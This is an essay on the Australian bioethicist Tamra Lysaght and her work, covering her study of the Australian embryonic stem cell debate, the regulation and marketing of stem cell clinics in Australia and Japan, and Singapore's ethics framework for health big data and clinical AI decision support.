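# Tamra Lysaght: a bioethicist's path from stem cell research to health data and AI

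## Training, academic posts and doctoral research

Tamra Lysaght is an Australian bioethicist who studies how societies argue about, regulate and come to trust new biomedical technologies. She has worked on stem cell treatments, genomics, health data sharing and artificial intelligence in healthcare. She is an associate professor at Sydney Health Ethics, a teaching and research centre at the University of Sydney, and a visiting associate professor at the National University of Singapore (NUS), where she worked for more than a decade. She has written most of her papers with colleagues, so the views in them are not hers alone.

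### Degrees and posts

In a *Member Spotlight* profile from the International Society for Stem Cell Research (ISSCR), Lysaght recalls going to university as an adult learner to enter the biotechnology industry rather than academia. She took a degree in biotechnology and business, but then departed from that plan by doing a doctorate in the history and philosophy of science at the University of Sydney. The Australian Stem Cell Centre, a national research body, supported the doctorate with a scholarship.

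Lysaght probably completed her doctorate between 2007 and 2009. Her research material runs to the end of December 2006, so she cannot have finished before 2007. She was "Dr" by March 2011, when she published *Marginalizing experience* (2011) with Little and Kerridge, one of two articles from the project. NUS had hired her as a research fellow in 2009, and such posts usually go to people who already have a doctorate, although universities sometimes appoint people whose thesis is still under examination.

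According to the University of Oxford's *Tamra Lysaght* profile, she joined the Centre for Biomedical Ethics at the National University of Singapore (NUS) in 2009, was a senior research fellow at the university's Asia Research Institute from 2012 to 2014, and joined the medical faculty in 2014. There she directed research and one phase of the ethics and law curriculum for medical students. She and Benjamin Capps extended her doctoral work to Singapore in *Public discourses of stem cell science in Singapore (1997-2010)*, which divided the country's stem cell debate into five phases. Her research then moved to clinics that sell stem cell treatments and, by the end of the 2010s, to big data and AI. According to an NUS staff page, she was lead investigator on competitive grants worth more than S$1.6 million in Singapore and had a part in Australian grants worth over A$1.4 million.

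She moved to Sydney sometime between 2021 and the autumn of 2024. The ISSCR profile describes her as an assistant professor in Singapore, working with Australian colleagues on a project that appears to have begun in 2021. The speaker biography for a 2024 conference, on the Broad Institute's *Tamra Lysaght* page, places her at Sydney. The NUS staff page describes her as a visitor and lists no publication later than 2022. This is only weak evidence of an earlier move, because staff pages can be out of date.

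The National University of Singapore's *A/Prof Tamra Lysaght* page lists both current posts, and there is later evidence of both. The University of Sydney's *Sydney Health Ethics* page lists a 2026 article on data governance that Lysaght co-wrote. She also co-leads the National University of Singapore's *Health Data Governance* research grant, which the funders extended to February 2026.

Her visiting post covers both biomedical ethics and the university's Centre for Infectious Disease Emergency Response, which reflects a smaller line of her work. From 2014 to 2017 she led a project on pandemic planning and One Health, an approach that treats human, animal and environmental health as connected. The project's main product was *Justice is the Missing Link in One Health* (2017), a study in Singapore that used several research methods. In 2022 she and four colleagues used Singapore's experience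 of COVID-19 to develop ethical guidance on the professional oversight of emergency treatments.

Lysaght has also held positions in three professional bodies. She became vice-chair of the Human Genome Organisation's Committee on Ethics, Law and Society in 2016 and still held that position at the time of the 2024 conference. She joined the ISSCR in 2004, served on its public education committee until 2006, and later served on its public policy committee. In the Australasian Association of Bioethics and Health Law, she co-led the empirical bioethics stream in 2017, was secretary in 2020, and now sits on the executive committee.

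### Empirical bioethics and the Australian stem cell debate

Lysaght calls herself an empirical bioethics scholar. Empirical bioethics uses the methods of social science, such as interviews, surveys and close analysis of texts, to inform moral questions that a philosopher might try to answer by argument alone, such as whether it is wrong to destroy a human embryo. Moral arguments about policy usually have factual premises that a researcher can investigate, about who stands to lose, what they care about and whether anybody listens to them, although what people think does not settle what is right.

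Her doctoral project did this for a dispute over two techniques. The first was research with embryonic stem cells, which come from an embryo a few days old and can become any tissue in the body. Scientists first isolated human embryonic stem cells in 1998, and extracting them destroys the embryo. The second, somatic cell nuclear transfer, is a form of cloning in which a scientist replaces the nucleus of an egg with that of an ordinary body cell and prompts the egg to develop into an embryo. Stem cells from this embryo would match the person who gave the body cell, so that person's immune system might not reject them. Opponents of both techniques preferred adult stem cells, which researchers can take from bone marrow or the lining of the nose without destroying an embryo.

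In 2002 the Australian Parliament passed two Acts that banned nuclear transfer for any purpose and confined embryo research to surplus embryos that fertility clinics had created before April of that year. Parliament also required a review after three years. An independent Legislation Review Committee reported in December 2005 and recommended that scientists be allowed to create cloned embryos for research. A year later, after heated public debate, Parliament agreed but kept the ban on cloning to produce a child.

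To study that argument, Lysaght gathered 109 opinion pieces from 2005 and 2006 in two national and twelve metropolitan newspapers. She chose opinion pieces because their authors openly state what ought to happen. She left out news reports, which follow the conventions of journalism, and blogs, whose authors are often hard to identify. She also interviewed 23 people, 14 in favour of the change and nine against. She found them among the opinion writers and among people who had made submissions or presentations to the review.

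Three older colleagues shaped the project. Miles Little, an emeritus professor at Sydney's Centre for Values, Ethics and the Law in Medicine, supplied its theory. He argued that an important public event draws together "discourse communities", groups with common values and vocabulary, which disperse when the issue fades. Ian Kerridge, a bone marrow transplant physician, directed the same centre and co-wrote both articles. Rachel Ankeny co-supervised the project. She holds a doctorate in history and philosophy of science from Pittsburgh, according to the University of Adelaide's *Prof Rachel Ankeny* page.

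### How a description carried a moral claim

Of the 56 people who wrote the opinion pieces, 26 advocated a more liberal law, 25 opposed one and five took no clear position. Lysaght and Kerridge (2012), in *Rhetoric, power and legitimacy*, searched the texts for "science claims", statements that rely on the authority of science, and found an almost total split between the two sides. Twenty-two opponents but no advocates described embryos in terms that implied moral status (a claim to protection for the embryo's own sake), while 17 advocates and no opponents implied the reverse. All 26 advocates wrote that embryonic stem cells or nuclear transfer had medical potential, and 18 opponents denied it.

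The figures on medical potential are more telling. A person can accept that embryonic stem cells might cure people and still think it wrong to use them. One opponent took this view in an interview and called the scientific question "almost irrelevant". Yet most opponents who wrote for newspapers disputed the science.

An example from each side makes the mechanism plain. Bob Turner and Joanne Knott, who supported the change, described the cloned embryo as a "tiny cluster of cells", barely visible under a microscope and never to be implanted in a womb. It was human cellular material, they concluded, and not a human being. Angela Shanahan, writing against the research in the same newspaper, accepted that the embryo was a cluster of cells but pointed to its "entire and unique genetic code", which in her view made it a unique human being. The two pieces hardly disagree about biology. They part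 over an unstated premise: for Turner and Knott size and the intention to implant matter morally, and for Shanahan a human genome does. No laboratory result could decide between them. (Shanahan's premise also has an awkward consequence, which Lysaght and Kerridge leave alone. A cloned embryo copies the nuclear genome of whoever gave the body cell, so it is not genetically unique.)

Values also affected the debate less obviously, through the standard of proof. John Martin, an emeritus professor who opposed the change, objected that no animal experiment had yet proved nuclear transfer useful for treating any disease. Even if he was right, that is a reason not to begin the research only if such research needs proof of success in advance, and few people would demand that of a study on skin cells. Lysaght and Kerridge trace the demand to a prior judgement that embryos have the moral status of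 persons. The same seems to me true of advocates, since anyone who finds the existing evidence good enough has also decided how much an embryo matters.

This evidence led Lysaght and Kerridge to the first of the project's two conclusions, that participants used science as a rhetorical resource, more to win than to inform. The interviews also supported this conclusion, as people on both sides put their qualifications first and separated their personal convictions from their professional opinions. Advocates dismissed scientists who opposed the research as religious, while opponents dismissed those who supported it as lobbyists or as specialists in the wrong field.

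The word "resource" is a problem because it suggests that people pick a side first and then use the science to support it. The counts cannot establish that order, since someone might oppose embryonic stem cell research because they had come to believe the cells were useless. One scientist among the opponents insisted in his interview that his objections were strictly scientific, and Lysaght and Kerridge treat this as a bid for legitimacy. They may be right, but if opponents confirm the thesis both when they appeal to ethics and when they deny doing so, it is hard to see what an interviewee could have said against it.

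### Patients and donors

The second conclusion, which Lysaght and colleagues argue for in the 2011 article with Little, is that alliances between scientists, churches, politicians and other established groups pushed aside people who spoke from experience, both the patients who hoped for treatments and the women who gave eggs or embryos. Patients did get a hearing, often a sympathetic one, but their stories carried less weight than scientific evidence. One opponent called them "the classic dupes in all this". A patient advocate found that insulting, and told the interviewer that the disease would probably be fatal before any therapy arrived. Another opponent, who had recently lost a close relative to a chronic disease, said more gently that suffering gives a person a stake in the outcome but no special authority to set ethical limits.

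Donors faced a more personal risk. One former IVF patient, a practising Anglican, described hearing that couples who gave their stored embryos to research were treating the embryos as a commodity. She came to feel like an outcast and left her diocese. Lysaght and colleagues call such cases "dysempowerment", in which a person takes an event as an affront to their dignity and becomes less able to respond.

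The interviews are affecting and show that some people suffered for speaking, but the general claim needs more evidence. Patients belonged to the alliance that won the vote, even if they lost standing. Lysaght and colleagues reply, in effect, that patients gained influence only by joining forces with scientists and doctors, and that their stories almost always vanish from policy documents. But the study excluded policy documents, and the article relies on earlier work by Little for the point about patients' stories. It also doesn't report how many of the 56 opinion writers were patients or donors, which would have been the obvious way to measure their absence. The evidence on egg donors in particular is thin, because the only person the article quotes from the donor side is the IVF patient, who was talking about embryos.

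### Limits of the study

Lysaght selected the 23 interviewees to cover a range of interests. This is a sensible way to find out what kinds of argument exist, but it does not reliably show how common each one is. Newspaper editors had already selected the opinion pieces and may have preferred writers with credentials. Much of the coding depended on what a phrase implied about an embryo, but neither article reports that a second reader checked it independently.

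Another worry is that during the study Kerridge sat on the Legislation Review Committee, whose advice was under debate. The 2011 article discloses this, but the accepted manuscript of the 2012 article does not mention it, and both declare no conflicts of interest. Loane Skene, one of the opinion writers studied, helped lead the committee, and the pool of interviewees included people who had made submissions to it. The articles do not read like a defence of the committee. Lysaght and colleagues criticise Skene's comparison between cloned embryos and skin grafts as sharply as they criticise opponents' arguments. Still, in the cases they quote, only opponents belittle patients or donors, and a reader cannot tell whether the debate was really like that or only seemed so from Kerridge's position on the committee.

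The Australian Stem Cell Centre, which paid for the scholarship, was also involved in the public debate. Its chief executive took part, and one interviewee complained about its lobbyists. Lysaght served on its education committee from 2006 to 2008. Both articles acknowledge the scholarship, and neither argues for or against embryo research, so the connection is more a reason to read them carefully than to distrust them.

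Lysaght and Kerridge blame a process in which people can only support or oppose a bill, and they end by proposing deliberative forums where a wider range of people would help make the decision. They could not test this proposal because their material included no such forum, and they concede that deliberation would have its own limits. Lysaght returned to the idea a decade later in Singapore, where she and her colleagues put a question about health data to a citizens' jury, a group of lay people who hear evidence, deliberate and give a reasoned verdict.

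## Comparing stem cell rules and clinics across countries

After her doctorate, Lysaght turned from embryonic stem cells to autologous ones, which a doctor takes from a patient and returns to the same patient. Transplants of a patient's own blood-forming cells prolong life in some diseases, such as leukaemia and lymphoma. But nearly everything else that private clinics sell as autologous stem cell treatment is disputed. A typical clinic removes fat by liposuction, concentrates the cells in it and injects them into a joint or a vein to treat conditions from arthritis to dementia, before any trial has shown that this works.

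Whether a clinic may offer a stem cell treatment depends largely on how the law classifies the cells. If they are a product, like a drug, the maker must first convince a regulator that they are safe and effective. If they are part of a medical procedure, like a skin graft, the doctor decides, and a medical board or a court can usually object only afterwards.

Lysaght worked on this problem with a fairly stable group. It included Megan Munsie, a stem cell scientist at the University of Melbourne; Wendy Lipworth, a medically trained bioethicist, and Cameron Stewart, a legal scholar, both at the University of Sydney; Douglas Sipp, who followed the stem cell trade from Japan; and Kerridge, from the doctoral project. According to the National University of Singapore, she led a S$100,000 project on fat-derived cells in Singapore, Japan and Australia from 2014 to 2016. She was also a partner investigator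 on a 2015–2018 Australian grant of A$630,000 for research on regulating autologous cells.

### Five sets of rules

For years the usual explanation for stem cell clinics was weak regulation in countries such as China, Thailand and India. By the mid-2010s clinics had also spread in Australia, Japan and the United States, though much less in Singapore and the United Kingdom. In *Ethical and Regulatory Challenges with Autologous Adult Stem Cells*, Lysaght, Kerridge and colleagues (2017) compared the laws and official guidance of these five countries. All five are rich and invest heavily in biomedicine, so differences in their rules might explain the differences in their markets.

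The rules mostly depend on how much the laboratory has altered the cells and whether the cells will do the same job in their new place as in their old one. Fat cells infused into a vein to treat Parkinson's disease do not do the same job, so in the United States they need approval as a drug. But the American definition of "minimal" alteration requires only that processing leave the cells' relevant characteristics unchanged, which leaves clinics room to dispute whether their processing qualifies. Australia's rules depended more on who did the work. A 2011 order exempted a patient's own cells from oversight by the product regulator if a registered doctor collected them and prepared them, or supervised the preparation, for a single course of treatment. Singapore had no specific law on cells and exempted medicines that a doctor prepared for his or her own patient.

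Comparing the rules did not explain why the countries' stem cell markets differed. All five countries require trial evidence for heavily processed cells and give doctors some freedom to use lightly processed ones. The United States appeared to have the strictest written rules but still had a large number of clinics. Singapore's law was less clear than Australia's, yet Singapore's clinics seemed to limit themselves to cosmetic uses.

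Lysaght and colleagues cautiously suggest that medical boards may matter more than product law. Britain's board struck off Robert Trossel in 2010 for injecting multiple sclerosis patients with an unjustified cell preparation, and Singapore's disciplined three doctors, although a court overturned one of those verdicts. The suggestion is plausible but weakly supported, because neither board's cases involved patients' own cells, and Australia disciplined at least three practitioners with no visible effect on the trade in stem cell treatments.

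They also write that there is "little question" that the 2011 order encouraged Australian clinics, which seems to conflict with their conclusion that the rules do not explain the pattern. Both can be true if a loophole lets a market grow only where there is also something else, such as strong demand or timid enforcement. We cannot tell from legal texts whether this is the case, because they set out what a regulator may do, not how often it does it. The modest practical recommendations are clearer guidance for doctors, more consistent definitions across borders, and using existing consumer law against clinics that advertise falsely.

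### What the clinics advertised

For *Open for business* (2017), Munsie, Lysaght and four colleagues searched Google in English and Japanese for terms related to stem cell therapy and found websites promoting 88 clinics in Japan and 70 in Australia.

Japanese clinics mainly offered cosmetic treatments, above all breast enhancement, while Australian ones concentrated on joints, tendons and ligaments, according to EuroStemCell's public information summary, *Japan and Australia's online market for unproven stem cell treatments*. About 83 per cent of the Japanese clinics were purely cosmetic, against 37 per cent of the Australian. The Australian share may be lower, because the medical news site the limbic reports that 54 of the 70 Australian clinics sold injections for illnesses, which would leave 16, or about 23 per cent. Most clinics in both countries said they took the cells from fat.

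The clinics drew heavily on science in their marketing, citing other people's research and listing their doctors' memberships of professional associations. Many of these associations opposed testing the treatments in clinical trials. Several clinics used patient testimonials despite bans on them. Three clinics in Japan and two in Australia displayed clinical trial registration numbers but appeared to sell the same treatment to people outside the trial.

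This is good evidence of what clinics claimed, which a regulator could use to prosecute false advertising, but it is poorer evidence of how large the market was. A website may stay online after its clinic closes, some clinics rely on word of mouth, and a higher count than in earlier surveys may partly reflect a better search. Websites also can't show how many people bought a treatment, what happened to them, or what the treatment contained. *Autologous Stem Cell 'Therapies' in Australia* (2020), a policy brief on regulatory reform, warns that many of the products may contain no stem cells at all.

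### Japan's faster route

Japan appears in both studies because it had recently rewritten its rules. It passed new laws in 2013, partly to speed up treatments made from induced pluripotent stem (iPS) cells, which are body cells reprogrammed to behave like embryonic stem cells. The laws were also a response to the country's growing reputation as a destination for unproven treatments. One law requires hospitals and clinics to process cells in a licensed facility and submit their plans to a certified committee. It sorts treatments into three levels of risk.

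The other law covers companies that want to sell a product, and it created the faster route. A company first runs a small trial to show that the product is safe and probably works. The health ministry can then grant conditional approval for up to seven years, and public insurance can cover the product. While the product is on sale, the company collects data on the patients who receive it. The company must apply again before the approval expires, and the ministry then decides whether to grant full approval.

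Lysaght criticised Japan's system in a sole-authored 2017 paper, "Accelerating Regenerative Medicine: The Japanese Experiment in Ethics and Regulation". EuroStemCell's *Japan's venture in regulating regenerative medicines*, which appears to summarise the same paper under another title, gives her main objections: that companies and clinics could exploit the framework, that official permission would lend credibility to unproven treatments, and that failures could damage the reputation of stem cell research well beyond Japan.

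In September 2015 the ministry conditionally approved HeartSheet, a patch of cells grown from a patient's own muscle to treat severe heart failure, after a trial with seven patients and no control group. It cost about US$122,000. In the five-country review, Lysaght and colleagues objected that this moved the investment risk from the developer to taxpayers and to patients, who owed a 30 per cent share. (Japan caps patients' monthly payments, so few would have owed close to the full 30 per cent.) They also doubted the arrangements for clinics, because more than 128 committees were interpreting guidance that had no legal force.

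Defenders of Japan's route argue that some patients cannot wait for full approval. FDLI's *Japan's Regenerative Medicine Regulatory Pathways* points out that under ordinary rules a product at this stage would still be in clinical trials, whereas under the Japanese scheme insured patients can already receive it. InSight+'s *A new Japanese stem cell treatment raises hopes and ethical questions* reports that supporters, especially libertarian critics of drug regulation, see the system as the future of medical innovation. Their case is strongest when treatment must start quickly. For Stemirac, a treatment for spinal cord injury, doctors are supposed to collect bone marrow within about 31 days of the accident, so a patient injured in 2019 could not have benefited from a full approval years later.

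The argument depends on sales producing the missing evidence, which they may not do. Patients who can get a treatment through their insurance have little reason to enter a trial in which they might receive a placebo. Companies then compare treated patients with other patients, who may differ in ways that affect recovery. Recruitment can also be slow. HeartSheet's maker had to provide data on 60 treated patients within five years but had fewer than ten halfway through, according to *Review Mechanisms for Advanced Medical Therapies in Japan and Thailand*. The ministry gave it three more years.

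### What became of the products

Eight products had entered the route by March 2026, and three of them have since reached a decision or left the market.

| Product | Evidence at conditional approval | Evidence after sale | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| HeartSheet (heart failure) | 7 patients, no controls; heart function better in none, worse in 2 | 49 treated patients against 102 controls; no benefit shown | Full approval refused, July 2024 |
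| Collategene (gene therapy for leg ulcers) | Randomised trial with 46 patients and an uncontrolled study with 10 | Earlier results not reproduced | Maker withdrew its application; approval lapsed, June 2024 |
| Stemirac (spinal cord injury) | 13 patients analysed, no controls; 12 improved | Two comparisons with outside controls; figures unpublished in mid-October 2026 | Ministry panel backed full approval, October 2026 |

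The two failures do not show that the route is flawed, since provisional approval would mean little if no product ever lost it. In *Japan's Conditional/Time‐Limited Early Approval System in Regenerative Medicine*, Hakariya, Ozaki and colleagues (2025) think that the ministry judged HeartSheet's final data fairly and that in this sense the system worked. They are less sure that the product deserved approval in 2015, when it had not improved heart function in any patient. That supports Lysaght's complaint about under-tested products, and HeartSheet stayed on sale for nearly nine years.

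Stemirac is evidence for the other side, though it is not yet clear how strong. The Japanese journalist 春夏冬 (2026) reported in *脊髄損傷の再生医療製品「ステミラック注」、本承認を部会が了承 条件・期限付き承認から初* that the health minister called it the first product to go from conditional to full approval. Formal approval was still to come, the panel had met in private, and neither the ministry nor the maker had released the follow-up results. Those results matter because many people regain some function in the months after a spinal injury without any cell treatment.

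The other five products still have provisional approval, which ends between 2028 and 2032. Two of them, ReHeart for heart failure and Amchepry for Parkinson's disease, won conditional approval in March 2026, the first iPS cell products to do so anywhere. Public insurance has since covered both, according to 塚崎 (2026), in *〈iPS細胞製品が保険適用〉日本が再生医療を｢産業化｣するために不可欠なこと*. News On Japan's *First Parkinson's Patient Receives iPS Cell Treatment at Kyoto University Hospital* reported that the first Amchepry patient since approval, a woman in her fifties, was back at work by the end of October. That is encouraging for her, but conditional approval is supposed to lead to stronger evidence than a single recovery.

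Lysaght also worked with people who develop such products. In 2018 she published "A Roundtable on Responsible Innovation with Autologous Stem Cells in Australia, Japan and Singapore" with Munsie, Stewart and eight others, including a Y. Sawa, presumably the Yoshiki Sawa who led the HeartSheet trial. Such a roundtable can show where developers and critics agree on responsible practice, but it does not test whether a treatment works or how clinics behave.

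### The death of Sheila Drysdale

In December 2013, Sheila Drysdale, a 75-year-old woman with advanced dementia, went to the private Sydney clinic of Ralph Bright, a cosmetic surgeon. Bright removed about half a litre of her fat, from which the clinic said it had derived 1.5 billion stem cells. The plan was to return them through a vein later that day. Afterwards she was drowsy and had low blood pressure, but the clinic discharged her, and she died at her nursing home less than three hours later.

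A deputy coroner found that she died of blood loss after the liposuction. He blamed Bright for not making sure she had stopped taking a medicine that hinders clotting, missing the signs of bleeding and not sending her to hospital. He also wrote that the treatment had some of the hallmarks of "quack" medicine.

In *The Deadly Business of an Unregulated Global Stem Cell Industry*, Lysaght, Lipworth and colleagues (2017) concede that bleeding is a known risk of liposuction, but object that the patient was exposed to it when no published research showed that cells obtained this way help people with dementia. They list six earlier deaths after stem cell procedures, in Germany, Ecuador, Japan, China and Florida, and argue that clinics worldwide exploit vague rules and the language of "innovation" to avoid the checks that protect people in trials.

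Clinics commonly defend themselves by appealing to the patient's right to choose. Lysaght and colleagues respond that a doctor's duty of care does not end when the patient has the facts. They add that, in law, nobody can validly consent to a serious intervention without a clinical justification, such as a real therapeutic benefit, so a procedure without one may amount to assault.

This seems too strong as a general rule, since people consent to cosmetic liposuction every day even though it cures nothing. The argument works better for Drysdale because her husband decided for her. Someone who decides for another person has to act in that person's interests, which gives him much less freedom to take risks than he would have with his own body. Bright had treated the husband for arthritis, and the deputy coroner suspected that Bright had not fully explained how little evidence there was that the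 treatment worked for dementia.

### Australia closes the gap

Australia's regulator, the Therapeutic Goods Administration, narrowed the 2011 exemption from July 2018. A patient's own cells are now fully exempt from its oversight only when a doctor prepares and uses them in an accredited hospital. Elsewhere, lightly processed cells used for their original function get a partial exemption, and the rest need approval as biological products. Clinics may no longer advertise such treatments to the public. A private clinic that wanted to treat dementia with a patient's own fat cells would now need approval for them.

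The change closely matches what Lysaght's group wanted, but no direct evidence shows that their research caused it. The regulator had asked for public submissions on the exemption in 2015, two years before the main papers came out. By August 2016, the Medical Council of New South Wales, the Australian Academy of Science and the National Health and Medical Research Council had all proposed stronger rules, according to the University of Sydney's *Stem cells* (2016). The coroner's findings had added to the pressure, so the group was probably one of several influences.

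### Patients' decisions

Even under tighter rules, patients have to choose between trials, innovative treatments and treatments sold by clinics abroad. From 2021 to 2024 Lysaght was the fifth-named chief investigator on "Improving decisions about access to stem cell interventions", an Australian government grant of almost A$800,000. In her ISSCR profile she describes working with patient advocacy groups on guidance that would help patients and doctors decide together. Her university publication list, which ends in 2022, includes no results from the project, and no later results seem to have attracted notice.

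Such work needs evidence beyond websites and legal texts. *Autologous Stem Cell 'Therapies' in Australia* notes that there were no reliable figures on how many patients the clinics had treated, so nobody can calculate a rate from the known deaths and injuries. The cases that reach a coroner or a newspaper are also likely to be the worst, while a patient who only lost money may never complain. Interviews help in part, and *The direct-to-consumer market for stem cell-based interventions in Australia* explored patients' experiences, but only systematic reporting could show how often the treatments do harm. Lee and Lysaght have called for an international approach to monitoring harms and benefits.

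## The Singapore big data framework and the paper on AI in healthcare

Lysaght came to artificial intelligence through patient data. Software that predicts the course of a disease has to learn from the records of earlier patients, so somebody must decide who may use those records, for what purpose and with whose permission. She had already encountered this problem in cancer genetics.

### From tumour genetics to AI

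Tumour profiling reads a cancer's genes to help doctors choose a drug. It can also reveal inherited mutations that matter to the patient's relatives, and researchers want to pool the results. For *Ethical frameworks for obtaining informed consent in tumour profiling*, Bylstra, Lysaght and colleagues (2017) interviewed 25 patients and 11 clinicians at Singapore's national cancer centre to find out what patients should be asked to agree to. The patients understood little of the genetics, and the clinicians said they had no time to explain it in depth. Both groups still accepted that doctors should offer patients the option of sharing their data, without names, in Singapore and abroad.

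Bylstra and colleagues favoured broad consent, in which a patient agrees to a range of future research rather than to one named study. This is an awkward conclusion to draw from interviews with people who found the test confusing. To address this, they proposed other protections alongside consent, such as accountability and openness about how institutions store and share the data. The evidence for public support is also modest, because only 11 of the 74 clinicians they contacted took part and the patients all came from breast cancer clinics.

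In 2018 Lysaght began leading a S$581,256 project on health data sharing and public trust, according to the National University of Singapore. She also took on a role in national AI policy that year. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which promotes and regulates Singapore's digital economy, was setting up an Advisory Council on the Ethical Use of AI and Data to help the government write voluntary guidance for companies. According to IMDA's *Composition of the Advisory Council on the Ethical Use of AI* (2018), the council had eleven members, including leaders from Google, Microsoft and Alibaba, and could call on outside experts. The university lists Lysaght as an "Expert Panelist", so she most likely sat not on the council itself but on one of the two supporting panels planned in IMDA's *Artificial Intelligence Governance and Ethics Initiatives* (2018), one of legal and technical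 experts and the other of international experts.

Her main work on AI came out of a third appointment that year, to an international working group on big data. An initiative described on the NUS Centre for Biomedical Ethics' *Science, Health and Policy-relevant Ethics in Singapore (SHAPES)* page hosted the group. The group met in March 2018 and presented its drafts at a conference from 30 November to 1 December, where clinicians, officials and other experts gave written comments on each draft. Seven outside reviewers then read the revised text, including Patrick Tan, who had co-written the tumour profiling study with Lysaght.

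Graeme Laurie, a law professor at the University of Edinburgh, and E Shyong Tai, of the endocrinology division at Singapore's National University Hospital, co-chaired the working group. Vicki Xafis, of the NUS bioethics centre, was lead author of the general framework. Its twelve authors included Lysaght, as well as Wendy Lipworth and Cameron Stewart, who had worked with her on stem cell research. Lysaght was lead author of the companion paper on AI, which she wrote with Xafis, the legal scholar Hannah Yeefen Lim and Kee Yuan Ngiam, a surgeon at Tai's hospital. In January 2021 Lysaght, Laurie, Xafis and three others ran online workshops on how to use the framework.

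### Sixteen values and six steps

Researchers have traditionally protected people by removing their names from data and asking for their consent. In *An Ethics Framework for Big Data in Health and Research*, Xafis, Schaefer and colleagues (2019) argue that large linked datasets weaken both protections. Someone who combines several datasets may be able to identify people even though their names have been removed. And patients cannot give informed consent to uses nobody has thought of yet, by organisations far removed from the clinic that collected their data.

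Their alternative requires decision-makers to justify each use of data by reference to sixteen values. Nine are substantive, meaning that the outcome of a decision should realise them: harm minimisation, integrity, justice, liberty or autonomy, privacy, proportionality, public benefit, solidarity and stewardship. The other seven are procedural and govern how people reach the decision: accountability, consistency, engagement, reasonableness, reflexivity, transparency and trustworthiness. Three broader concerns underlie all sixteen: respect for persons, the vulnerability of the people the data describe, and social licence, which is public acceptance of an activity as legitimate, beyond legal permission.

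Decision-makers apply the framework's values, which are not ranked in advance, in six steps. First, they state the problem. Second, they identify the relevant values, and third, they list the possible actions. Fourth, they weigh those actions against the values and the context, a step that Xafis and colleagues call deliberative balancing and admit is the hardest. Fifth, they choose the option with the strongest ethical support and consider how their own position and interests have influenced the choice. Last, they explain the decision to everyone with a stake in it.

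### Four problems with clinical AI

Lysaght, Lim and colleagues (2019), in *AI-Assisted Decision-making in Healthcare*, apply this method to clinical decision support systems, software that analyses patient data and offers clinicians a diagnosis, prediction or recommendation. Older systems followed rules that people had written, while newer ones find patterns in large datasets. Sometimes even their engineers cannot explain how the newer systems reached a result.

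That opacity creates the first problem, which concerns accountability and transparency. If a doctor overrides the software and the patient comes to harm, a court would want to know what the software had taken into account and whether the doctor had missed it. In 2017 Singapore's Court of Appeal set a different standard of care for the advice a doctor gives than for diagnosis and treatment, so a doctor's legal position might depend on the stage at which they used the software. No court had tested this when Lysaght and colleagues wrote. They thought doctors could avoid much of the difficulty by treating the software's output as support for their own decision.

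The second problem is harm to groups. The paper's example is an insurer that uses the software's predictions to sort people with diabetes by how likely they are to follow a treatment plan. Patients with the money and time to manage their disease look like good risks and get cover for its complications. Poorer patients pay more or go without cover, and their health gets worse. Privacy law offers little protection, because the insurer needs only anonymous group profiles. Singapore, unlike the United States, had no law against this kind of discrimination.

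The third issue, by contrast, is the software's potential benefit. It might make a health system cheaper and better, for instance by helping a hospital find out quickly that a generic drug works as well as an expensive brand. A country that blocked the flow of patient data to prevent every possible harm would lose those gains, which also go to patients.

The fourth point is that doctors now have a double role, because their clinical notes feed the software as well as recording care. The software works better when doctors enter information in a structured way, as a researcher would, but a doctor who is typing for the dataset may give the patient less attention. Lysaght and colleagues suggest building data collection into ordinary clinical work so that nobody has to enter anything twice. This is the most original of their four points, since it applies even when the software is accurate and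 fair.

They then choose five of the sixteen values and turn them into duties.

| Value | Duties of developers | Duties of hospitals and doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Professional integrity | Program the system so that a qualified professional makes the final decision | Train staff to avoid over-reliance; leave moral judgements to doctors and patients |
| Justice | Disclose biases in the training data and build in ways to detect new ones | Share information on how the system performs |
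| Public benefit | Work with hospitals to reduce harm | Use the system only if evidence shows that its benefits outweigh its burdens |
| Transparency | Make each step of the logic open to questions | Do not rely on a recommendation whose logic they do not understand |
| Accountability | Make sure that recommendations are explainable | Take responsibility for every clinical decision |

### The intensive care app

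In the paper's main case, which is imaginary, a developer offers the head of a hospital's intensive care unit an app that predicts, in real time, which patients are likely to survive to discharge and recover their ability to function. The head of the unit has to decide whether to adopt it. With it, the hospital could spare dying patients painful treatment that will not help them, and could plan the use of its beds better.

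In the app's favour, Lysaght and colleagues point out that doctors already make such predictions and know how subjective they are. A second estimate that agrees with the doctor's could give the doctor more confidence and help a family accept that death is near. But some patients might lose treatment that would have saved them. The app might also underestimate survival for poorer groups, whose past outcomes were worse for social reasons, and relatives may feel the doctors have abandoned the patient to a machine.

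The most serious danger is a self-fulfilling prophecy. Suppose the app correctly gives each of 100 patients a 5 per cent chance of survival with full treatment, so that five would live. If the doctors rely on the score and withdraw treatment from everyone, all 100 die. The app's measured accuracy will then look excellent, and if it retrains on these records, it will give the next patient an even lower chance.

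Lysaght and colleagues want the app to record how the clinician reached each decision, so that biased data do not enter the retraining. Developers could then separate patients who died despite treatment from those who died after doctors withdrew it. This would limit the damage, but nobody would ever learn which five patients might have lived. The problem also predates the app. Doctors have long withdrawn treatment from patients they expected to die, so the records used to develop the first version already contain the results of earlier predictions.

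Lysaght and colleagues hold that saving money must stay secondary to improving care. If the hospital adopted the app mainly to cut costs, families could reasonably suspect that it was putting a price on the patient. If the hospital aims to spare patients useless suffering, it may count the freed beds as a further benefit. This rule is weak because it depends on the hospital's motive. A hospital can sincerely put patients first and still set the threshold for withdrawing treatment too high, and one that cares mostly about its budget can easily describe its aim as patient care. It would be more useful to ask what the hospital does when the app predicts a better outcome than expected and recommends costly treatment that the doctors had ruled out. A hospital that follows only the pessimistic predictions is probably using the app to save money.

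Lysaght and colleagues lean towards adopting the app, provided that doctors can understand its reasoning and remain responsible. They add that the public would have more confidence in decisions supported by advanced technology. They offer no evidence for this, and it is hard to reconcile with their own worry about relatives who feel abandoned to a machine.

### The X-ray comparison

Under the table's rule on transparency, a doctor who does not understand the logic of a recommendation should not rely on it. But Lysaght and colleagues also compare the software to an X-ray machine, and write that doctors need to know only the machine's performance and limits, not how it works inside. The comparison holds only if that is also enough for AI, in which case a doctor could properly rely on an opaque system with a good record in trials.

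They try to connect the two standards by mistakenly suggesting that published performance data would let a clinician understand how the algorithm weighs its evidence. Performance data usually consist of sensitivity, the share of sick patients a test correctly identifies, and specificity, the share of healthy patients it correctly clears. Two systems could score the same on both even if one relied on blood results and the other on the patient's postcode.

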